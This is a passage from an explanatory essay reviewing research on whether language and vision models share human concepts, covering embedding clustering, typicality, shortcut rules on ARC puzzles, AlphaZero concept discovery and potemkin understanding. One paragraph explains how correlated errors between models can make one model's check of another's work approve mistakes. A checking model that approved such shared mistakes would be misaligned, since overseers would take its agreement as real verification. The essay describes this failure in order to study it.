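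The researchers grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that receives no category names. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers set k to the number of human categories and measured how well the groups matched those categories.

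Their main measure was adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, I, is the number of bits of uncertainty about an item's human category that disappear once one knows its cluster. Random clusters would share some information with the categories too, so the measure subtracts the amount expected by chance:

AMI = (I − I_chance) / (H − I_chance).

H is usually the average uncertainty, or entropy, of the two groupings. A score of 0 means the groupings match no better than chance, and 1 means they are identical. Suppose a model puts 45 birds and 5 fruits in one cluster, and 5 birds and 45 fruits in the other. The uncertainty about an item's category is 1 bit before one knows its cluster and about 0.47 bits after, so I is about 0.53. Chance accounts for less than 0.01 of this, so the AMI is also about 0.53. An AMI near 0.5 can therefore mean that 90% of the items are in the right cluster,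 though the conversion is different when there are more categories.

Every model did better than chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for the embeddings entering a model's first layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides, whereas most current chatbots are decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed embedding, came close to the best scores of recent models.

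The models matched people much less well on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. BERT reached 0.38, but most decoders were below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best matched the ratings less well than the input embeddings did.

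Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 checkpoints. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 by step 100,000, then rose only slowly through step 557,000. During the slow phase, the best match to human categories moved from layer 29 to layer 23. They think the model was developing more efficient encodings. A researcher who watched only layer 29 could have mistaken this shift for a loss of the categories.

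### Does compression come at the cost of understanding?

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that language models compress information aggressively while people keep richer concepts that look inefficient but support flexible reasoning. They base this partly on a score that adds up two costs of grouping N items into clusters:

L = complexity + β × distortion

complexity = log₂N − (1/N) Σ n log₂n, where n is the size of each cluster.

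Complexity is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. It is zero if everything is in one cluster and highest if every item has its own cluster. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster. The researchers set β to 1. A lower L means a more efficient grouping.

Suppose a model's embeddings have only one dimension, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 9 and trout at 10, perhaps because penguins and trout both swim. The table compares the human grouping with the one k-means would find.

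| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / trout | 0.81 | 12.17 | 12.98 |
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, trout | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Shani and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, whose clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried. But the example also shows why this is weak evidence about people. The distances are between the model's embeddings, and k-means searches for the grouping that keeps those distances small. People group penguins with robins because of their feathers and eggs, which the embedding in the example leaves out. Human categories would therefore tend to have a higher L than the model's clusters, however efficiently people represented them.

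The inference from compression to poor understanding is even weaker. Shani and colleagues report no relationship between L and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the two correlation measures they give have opposite signs (−0.20 and 0.51). If compression substantially reduced the models' understanding, we would expect more efficient models to do worse on such tests.

The typicality result also depends on the method. The similarity between the embeddings of "robin" and "bird" reflects everything they encode, including how the two words are used in sentences, so a model could hold information about typicality that this comparison misses. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which fixed word embeddings predicted typicality poorly, whereas ratings requested from ChatGPT agreed with people's about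 as well as people's agreed with each other (0.60–0.64).

Models can still go wrong when they have to produce members of a category. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and hammers, and gave several models the same task. Overall, the models' answers agreed poorly with people's. Llama-3.1-70B was the best at producing real expressions, yet 18% of its answers did not occur in a large collection of Italian text. For example, it listed a five-armed candelabrum and then others, including one with 13 arms, extending a pattern in the language whether or not people talk about such candelabra.

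### Descriptions instead of single words

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a more favourable conclusion using the reverse dictionary task. They gave the open model LLaMA3-70B examples of descriptions paired with the matching words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They treated the activation from which the model predicted the answer, "moon", as its representation of the concept. After 24 examples, the model produced the exact word 89% of the time.

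The researchers used these representations to predict several kinds of human judgment and compared them with FastText, which gives each word a fixed embedding.

| Human judgment | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two concepts (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three (accuracy) | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Category of an object (accuracy) | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy on the odd-one-out task, and disagreement among people limits the highest achievable accuracy to about 68%. The representations did worst on this task when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare this with people blind from birth, who learn about colour mostly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. The representations could also rank animals by speed or size. In 48 of 52 such combinations of category and feature,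 they correlated with people's ratings at above 0.5.

The choice of models doesn't explain the contrast with Shani and colleagues, who also tested Llama models of up to 70 billion weights. The differences in method matter more. A single word gives a model little information, whereas by the end of a description it has combined many clues and is about to name the concept. The category test was also easier in Xu and colleagues' study, which supplied the human categories and checked which one each object's representation most resembled, while k-means had to find the categories itself. If k-means had divided animals into pets and wild animals, its score would have dropped, even though people also make that distinction. Finally, the studies used different human judgments, one of how similar two things are and the other of how typical a thing is of its category.

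Both results can be right, because a large language model has enough information to reconstruct many human categories even though its embeddings of single words don't fall neatly into those categories on their own. Xu and colleagues add that, when writing ordinary text, models may not use the representations measured in the study.

They also compared the model with 66 others. Models that named over 70% of the concepts correctly had similar representations, while those below 50% differed from one another in many ways. The more a model's representations resembled those of LLaMA3-70B, the better it did on other tests of language and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83). The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts this pattern. But all the models were text predictors of the same general design, so the result is little evidence of whether very different systems would converge.

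### Models that resemble one another more than people

When people think of "art", they may recall a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested whether models make such connections for abstract words. They repeated two psychology experiments with 21 models, asking each to list four or five properties or situations that came to mind for a word, and sorted the answers into types. In the first experiment, which used 293 nouns, the types were sensory or bodily experience, inner states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations.

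Models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned fewer inner states. To test whether models and people linked the same words to the same kinds of experience, the researchers correlated how often models and people gave each type of answer across all the words, then averaged the correlations. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. Models' answers correlated much more strongly with each other than with people's, even when the models came from different companies.

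Language differences could explain some of the gap, since the original words in this experiment were German and the models received English translations. But the second experiment, with different words and a different way of sorting the answers, gave nearly the same result (0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people). A language model did most of the sorting, but the correlations barely changed when two of the researchers sorted a sample of answers. The human figures set a high standard because averaging over a group removes individual quirks, and one person's answers would probably agree less well with the group's.

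Chlapanis and colleagues then had the models rate how strongly each of 751 nouns related to emotion, colour, morality and 11 other dimensions. The best model reached 0.76, compared with 0.87 for people, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that both tasks shared, models achieved 78% of the human level when rating but only 32% when listing properties. For example, models can rate a word as related to emotion, but they seldom include emotion when listing the word's properties. This is another reason one study can find close agreement with people and another very little, even for the same model and the same words.

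The researchers also found sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma models that tracked some of these dimensions. In one of the models, they artificially activated the feature most closely related to social content, and the share of social properties in the model's answers rose by 14.7 percentage points. So the feature could affect what the model listed, although this doesn't show how much the model normally relies on it.

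Models also often choose the same examples of concrete categories. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 short prompts such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, usually eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. Even when the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

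People's answers vary more. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers American students gave in a survey from around 2004, which asked them to list as many members of each category as they could. Only 31% of the students began their list of trees with "oak". On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that both covered. One exception was countries, where 66% of the students named their own. Some answers that were popular with students were rare among models. For example, 14% of students named an orange first when listing fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers did.

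These figures partly reflect the fact that each student gave one answer and each model gave several. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison with one vote per model, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer still received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the students', and the two groups had the same top answer in only five categories. But 92% of the models' votes were for something that at least one student had also named.

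The census measures something closer to typicality. It doesn't show that models have a narrower concept of a tree, because a model that always answers "oak" may still classify a maple correctly. The models have their own typical examples, which word frequency doesn't explain. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but carrots made up 92% of the vegetables and potatoes only 4 of the 828 answers.

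Some of the concentration comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched the overall favourite from 23% to 54%, partly because the model learned to answer questions at all. But the model already ranked the favourite first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not change this figure. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have made the model more consistent in giving the answers it already ranked highest. Chlapanis and colleagues similarly found that models without such training were moderately closer to people, though they still relied heavily on verbal associations.

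The similarity between models matters for concept alignment because developers often have one model check another's work. If both models depart from a human concept in the same way, the second will tend to approve the first one's mistakes, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the work is correct.

### Comparing a model's mistakes with a human hierarchy

Mistaking an oak for a maple is less worrying than mistaking it for an elephant, because oaks and maples are both trees. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) take a hierarchy of such categories written by people and measure how much of a model's uncertainty it accounts for.

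For each picture, the method adds up the model's probabilities within each group, so the probability of "tree" is the sum of those for maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. It then calculates the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂p, for the specific classes and again for the groups. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more options. The abstraction match is the amount by which it falls:

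match = H(classes) − H(groups).

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% to three classes in each of three pictures.

| Classes, in order of probability | H(classes) | H(groups) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, pine (all trees) | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Shark (fish), whale and dolphin (aquatic mammals) | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Elephant, mushroom, lamp (three different groups) | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

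The model looks equally unsure each time, but in the first picture it is certain that it sees a tree.

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to ResNet20, a small image network, and CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes and 20 broader groups. The network classified 67.7% of the test pictures correctly. For nearly half of the pictures, its confidence was concentrated in one class or one group, but these pictures accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, its confidence was split between at least four unrelated concepts. Its uncertainty matched the human categories better for pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, where 74% of it disappeared when those classes were combined into the group "people".

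A poor match may also result from how the hierarchy was designed. CIFAR-100 puts sharks with fish and whales with aquatic mammals, but a picture 32 pixels wide seldom shows gills or a blowhole, so a network trained only on such pictures could reasonably group sharks with whales. The dataset also splits vehicles into two groups, only because its designers put exactly five classes in every group. Whether the network's grouping is a problem depends on whether its users need to distinguish animals by biology or by appearance.

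Human sources can also differ from each other. Boggust and colleagues had four medical coding specialists compare the disease labels in a collection of hospital records with the World Health Organization's hierarchy, and the specialists found that the two did not always match. So a model that matched the records perfectly would still sometimes differ from the official categories.

The method can also give a model credit for partly correct answers. When the researchers tested a language model on the profession of a composer called Push Button, it failed to name the right profession but assigned all its probability to types of artist. However, the method uses only a model's outputs and relies on the assumption that a model confuses things because it represents them as similar, which is often reasonable but not always true. A model that distinguishes elephants from mushrooms perfectly well could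 still split its probability between them if a picture contains both.

### Concepts that people lack

A hierarchy that people wrote down cannot reveal a concept that no person has. Kim pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M, with a region M − H that only machines know. Some concepts are hard to explain even to other people. Kim, who is from Korea, describes *jeong* as an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and always takes time to grow. Explaining it fully would require teaching the listener a lot about Korean culture. Kim's example from machines is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players still discuss the move and have trouble generalising from it. Kim also expects that machine behaviour people are unprepared for will often come from M − H.

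Chess programs provide some evidence that models' concepts both overlap with people's and differ from them. McGrath and colleagues showed that AlphaZero came to represent many human chess concepts without seeing human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The researchers think the deeper layers, which drive the network's strong play, drift towards representations unlike human concepts. These layers may instead encode the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

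Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract concepts from M − H and teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves in a better and a worse continuation, they looked for a vector v such that

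v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero. This vector represents something more present throughout the preferred plan than in the alternatives. Reversing the inequality gives a vector for something the plan avoids.

Most vectors found this way were useless or applied only to a single position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues used an early checkpoint of AlphaZero as a student. They chose one that agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students that learned from a concept's positions improved more than students that learned from random AlphaZero positions. However, they also improved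 more on random positions, so some of their improvement was in general skill.

A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each vector by combining directions taken from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, then by combining the same number of directions from its activations on grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Passing this filter shows that a concept is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, but it can't rule out that some player has thought of it.

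Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation or name for the concept, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
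| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players' score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. There was no comparison group, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers consider this less likely because players at this level look for such moves anyway. Testing the players on concepts they had not studied would have helped to separate this general effect from learning the concepts themselves.

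One puzzle shows what such a concept might involve. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In the continuation AlphaZero calculated, White could later gain a lasting advantage by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less. Players already know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice pieces, so what is new is how AlphaZero combines these ideas and when it applies them.

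Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. The grandmaster who studied them apparently learned something, but still chose AlphaZero's move in only two of four new puzzles, up from none of four before studying the examples.

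## Does a correct answer show that the intended concept was used?

Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. But a player or a machine can find the right move for a different reason. A correct answer is evidence that a system used the intended concept only if a system using another concept would probably have answered differently.

### Cases that separate concepts

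In the tank example, only new kinds of photograph, such as a Soviet tank under cloud, could separate the four concepts. These photographs are useful even if the network sometimes errs. Suppose it makes random mistakes 5% of the time. It will then answer "yes" to a cloudy Soviet tank with probability 0.95 if it learned "Soviet" and 0.05 if it learned "sunny", so a "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "Soviet" by 19. A "yes" to a sunny Soviet tank does not change the odds, because it is equally likely under both concepts.

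Wrong answers can be informative too, if researchers work out beforehand what a rival concept would produce. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) does this with trap tasks, which resemble standard problems but make the usual method give a wrong result. On one trap, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly the wrong numbers that the researchers had predicted. Careless arithmetic would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers seven times. Stronger models did better, and the failure rate on traps based on a problem that the model could solve fell from 36% to 3% across the nine configurations.

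Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the rival concept. When nobody has, researchers can ask the system for its rule.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles he designed to measure a humanlike ability to reason with abstractions. Each puzzle shows a few coloured input grids and the output grids that a hidden rule turns them into. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A 2024 competition offered a grand prize for scoring above 85%, and after it a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a similar set of puzzles.

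ConceptARC is a simpler collection that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues made in 2023. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle, or 480 in all. In one puzzle, the input is a line of coloured cells and the output is a single cell with the colour from the middle of the line. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 solved this puzzle with a different rule. The model found the digits that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest.

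For example, if the line is blue, red, green, the digits are 1, 2, 3. Each digit occurs once, so Claude's rule returns 2, which stands for red, the middle colour. If the line is red, blue, green, the digits are 2, 1, 3. The middle colour is now blue, but Claude's rule still returns red.

Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a rule and an output grid. They sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, shortcuts that fitted the examples without capturing the intended concept, and rules that did not fit the examples. They compared these with rules that people had written for Moskvichev's study. For the results in the table, the models had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code.

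| Solver and form of the puzzle | Correct grids | Rules behind correct grids: intended / shortcut / wrong | Rules behind incorrect grids: intended / shortcut / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 73% / 21% / 6% | 9% / 52% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 80% / 10% / 9% | 30% / 21% / 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 72% / 20% / 8% | 6% / 25% / 65% |
| o3, images | 29% | 70% / 19% / 11% | 28% / 18% / 46% |
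| People, images | 73% | 91% / 4% / 5% | not collected |

The figures for people leave out the 19% of their correct answers for which the researchers could not classify the rule.

Counting correct and incorrect grids together, o3 and Claude stated the intended rule equally often with text, for about 57% of test grids, although o3's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher. About half of that difference came from grids that o3 got right using other rules. The rest came from grids that Claude got wrong despite stating the intended rule, sometimes only because the grid was in the wrong format. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of test grids but got only 29% right, often because it misread the picture. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated o3's grasp of the concepts with text and underestimated it with images.

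A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's output grid in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. This is reassuring, but when two rules produce the same grid, a match doesn't show which one the model used. Sorting the rules into groups also took judgment, and pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on a sample. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran each one three times on 48 test grids, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases.

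People saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no digits to sort. They might have used some of the same shortcuts if given text, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that high scores on the text version do not establish humanlike abstraction, though other researchers had treated them as evidence of it.

Some shortcuts give correct answers even on a puzzle's own test grids. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked for all the examples and would have worked for every test grid, but it would fail if the bottom shape filled the largest share of its rectangle.

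Replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols is a simple test for number shortcuts, since the intended rules do not depend on which digits are used. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that the model had fitted too closely to the usual digits during training. Symbols may also make the grids harder to read, so the drop does not directly measure how often the model used a shortcut.

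### Ten test grids per puzzle

A shortcut has more chances to fail when a puzzle has more test grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it can place dots inside and outside a rectangle, select the ones inside, and turn them green. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. They checked the puzzles by hand, and an independent annotator identified the intended concept for 97% of them.

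The best of the eight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. It did best on finding the centre (83%) and worst on counting (33%) and on telling whether things are the same or different (36%).

In 70% of puzzles, the model solved some of the ten grids but not others. It solved all ten in more than the roughly 1% of puzzles expected if its successes were spread at random (0.635¹⁰), but in fewer than the 63.5% expected if it had solved either all or none of the grids in each puzzle. It may have used rules that agreed with the intended one on only some inputs, or it may have made mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that always knew the rule and had a 90% chance of drawing each grid correctly would get all ten right in only 35% of puzzles.

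Another result suggests that too few examples were part of the problem, at least for VARC, a small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on the puzzles' examples. VARC solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles when it had three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when it had 24. Additional examples rule out more of the rival rules that fit the first few.

To see how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles, the researchers also recorded its activations after the third example and calculated how often a puzzle was closer to another with the same label than to one with a different label. Chance is 50%. In the early layers, puzzles with similar layouts were close together. In layer 39, the action mattered most. Puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, were closer in 73% of comparisons, while puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept were closer in 64.5%.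 The figure for actions barely changed when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

So the model grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, rather than by spatial concepts such as "inside and outside". That does not mean it lacked the spatial concepts, because distances reflect whatever varies most in the activations. In VARC, a cluster of puzzles about extending the edges of objects was subdivided by whether the objects were inside or outside a region. Mondorf and colleagues point out that these results are correlational. They did not alter the representations to see whether the answers changed.

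The evaluation covered only models with publicly available weights, so that others could reproduce the results. The strongest closed models might therefore do considerably better than 63.5%.

### What a model carries over to new tasks

Another approach is to teach a model new tasks and see how it generalises. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues do this with what they call an inductive bias probe. It examines the model's answers, whereas a linear probe examines its activations.

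In their simplest example, a piece moves along a line of five squares, starting on square 1. A model learns to predict the next move in long sequences of "left", "right" and "stay". The researchers want to know whether it has learned to keep track of the square, so they proceed as follows:

1. They give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They make 100 examples, each pairing a sequence of moves with the label of the square where it ends.
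3. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, which means training it further on this small set of data.
4. They record the copy's answers for other sequences.
5. They repeat all this with new labels until they have 100 copies.

The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2. A copy that relies on the square should give them the same answer, whatever the labels are. Sequences that end on different squares should often get different answers. The two measures are

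R-IB = P(same answer | same square)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different squares).

Both measures are necessary, because a model that always answers "1" would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. Two squares often receive the same label by chance, so the researchers rescale the measures so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 is an uninformative one.

The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored only 0.48 and 0.68, although the moves it rated most likely were always legal. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, where a transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. After fine-tuning, it tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. Here, too, the training did not determine which concept the model would learn. A model that predicts moves has to distinguish legal moves from illegal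 ones, but it often doesn't need the exact position of every piece.

The model had still learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to tell whether black or white had more pieces, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean a model will do badly on every new task that involves the concept.

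Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of their variation. They then applied the inductive bias probe, using new tasks that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The model often made similar predictions for very different situations, and different predictions for similar ones.

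They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time, so the data did not cause the model's failure.

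Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The model therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it could not calculate distances, let alone forces.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on ordinary coordinates instead, in a simplified version of the problem, and added noise to the past positions to keep small errors from building up. They then used linear probes to look for the shape of the ellipse and the force. When the model was given 100 past positions, the probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's shape and about 90% of the variation in the force. With only two past positions, they explained about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the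 force. The same type of network could thus become more like Kepler or more like Newton, depending on how many past positions it received.

The network that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented the force less well. But linear probes show only that a network represents the force. An inductive bias probe would test whether the second network would apply it to new tasks.

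### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Teachers often accept a correct definition as evidence that a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this usually works. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, a function that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

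if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Someone might think that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. Asking them for a definition would expose the mistake. A few questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A model might misunderstand haiku in other ways, so it could answer all of those questions correctly and still have the wrong concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

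In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme. When asked about that word, it correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even when they defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half that would be misclassified by guessing.

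Some of these tasks were hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept. For example, a model might have to invent a game, without using any number twice, in which a player's best strategy is to choose one action with a particular probability. Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to produce an example in game theory, but only 18% of the time in psychology. All seven models are also much less capable than current ones.

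A more basic objection is that people do the same thing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, says that students pass exams by memorising definitions and typical problems, without understanding much. If so, giving a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated parts of this objection. They tried a stricter keystone, which also required a model to classify several examples correctly, but passing it made the model only modestly more likely to get further examples right. They also addressed the worry that people would fail the tasks too, by presenting a selection of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. But they didn't give people the same tasks, so the study doesn't establish how much more often models fail than people after a correct definition.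 *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* does compare models with people. Models such as GPT-4o and o1 described physical concepts well in words, but were about 40% behind people at recognising the same concepts in abstract grids.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested each model's consistency by having it produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asking it in a separate query whether each one was an example. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about a third of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. A model with a single mistaken concept would apply it consistently, so a wrong definition alone does not explain GPT-4o's inconsistency.

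*PotARCin* (2026) combines this idea with ARC puzzles. Models wrote the hidden rule as a program, which the researchers could run and check. The researchers then looked at other tasks on the same puzzles for which a model had written a correct program but given a wrong answer. On the original ARC, only 21% of these wrong answers agreed with the model's own program, so in most of these cases the model had worked out the rule but did not apply it. In Beger and colleagues' study, models gave the rule and the grid in a single response, which may be one reason the two matched so often.

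## Does teaching a model human categories improve its generalisation?

Additional test cases can reveal that a model has learned an unintended concept, but they don't prevent it from learning one. Engineers can try to prevent this by changing the model's inductive bias. For example, a network that already treats a tank in sunshine as more like a tank under cloud than like a sunny field should be less likely to learn "sunny" from photographs that fit both "tank" and "sunny". People's similarity judgments are one possible source of such a bias.

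### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists often measure similarity with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background.

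Researchers can work out a network's choice from its activations. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations for two of the images, their similarity is

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ.

The two images with the highest similarity form a pair, and the remaining image is the odd one out. Suppose the similarity is 6 for the fox and the starfish, 5 for the fox and the cat, and 4 for the cat and the starfish. The cat is then the network's odd one out.

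In the THINGS dataset, 12,340 people made 4.7 million such choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. People often disagree, so even an excellent predictor would match only about 67% of the choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared many networks with people on this task. Among networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, larger ones classified images better but did not consistently agree more with people. Networks trained on captioned images or on larger and more varied collections agreed with people substantially more.

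### From 1,854 objects to ten million triplets

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used THINGS to reorganise the representations of existing networks. Fine-tuning a large network directly on so few pictures tends to make it fit those pictures and lose other skills. The researchers therefore used a second network, the teacher, to produce many more judgments like those people make. Their method, AligNet, has four steps:

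1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on captioned images, as the teacher. They left its weights unchanged and fitted a transformation of its activations, x′ = Wx + b, to people's judgments. This raised its accuracy on THINGS from 44% to 62%.
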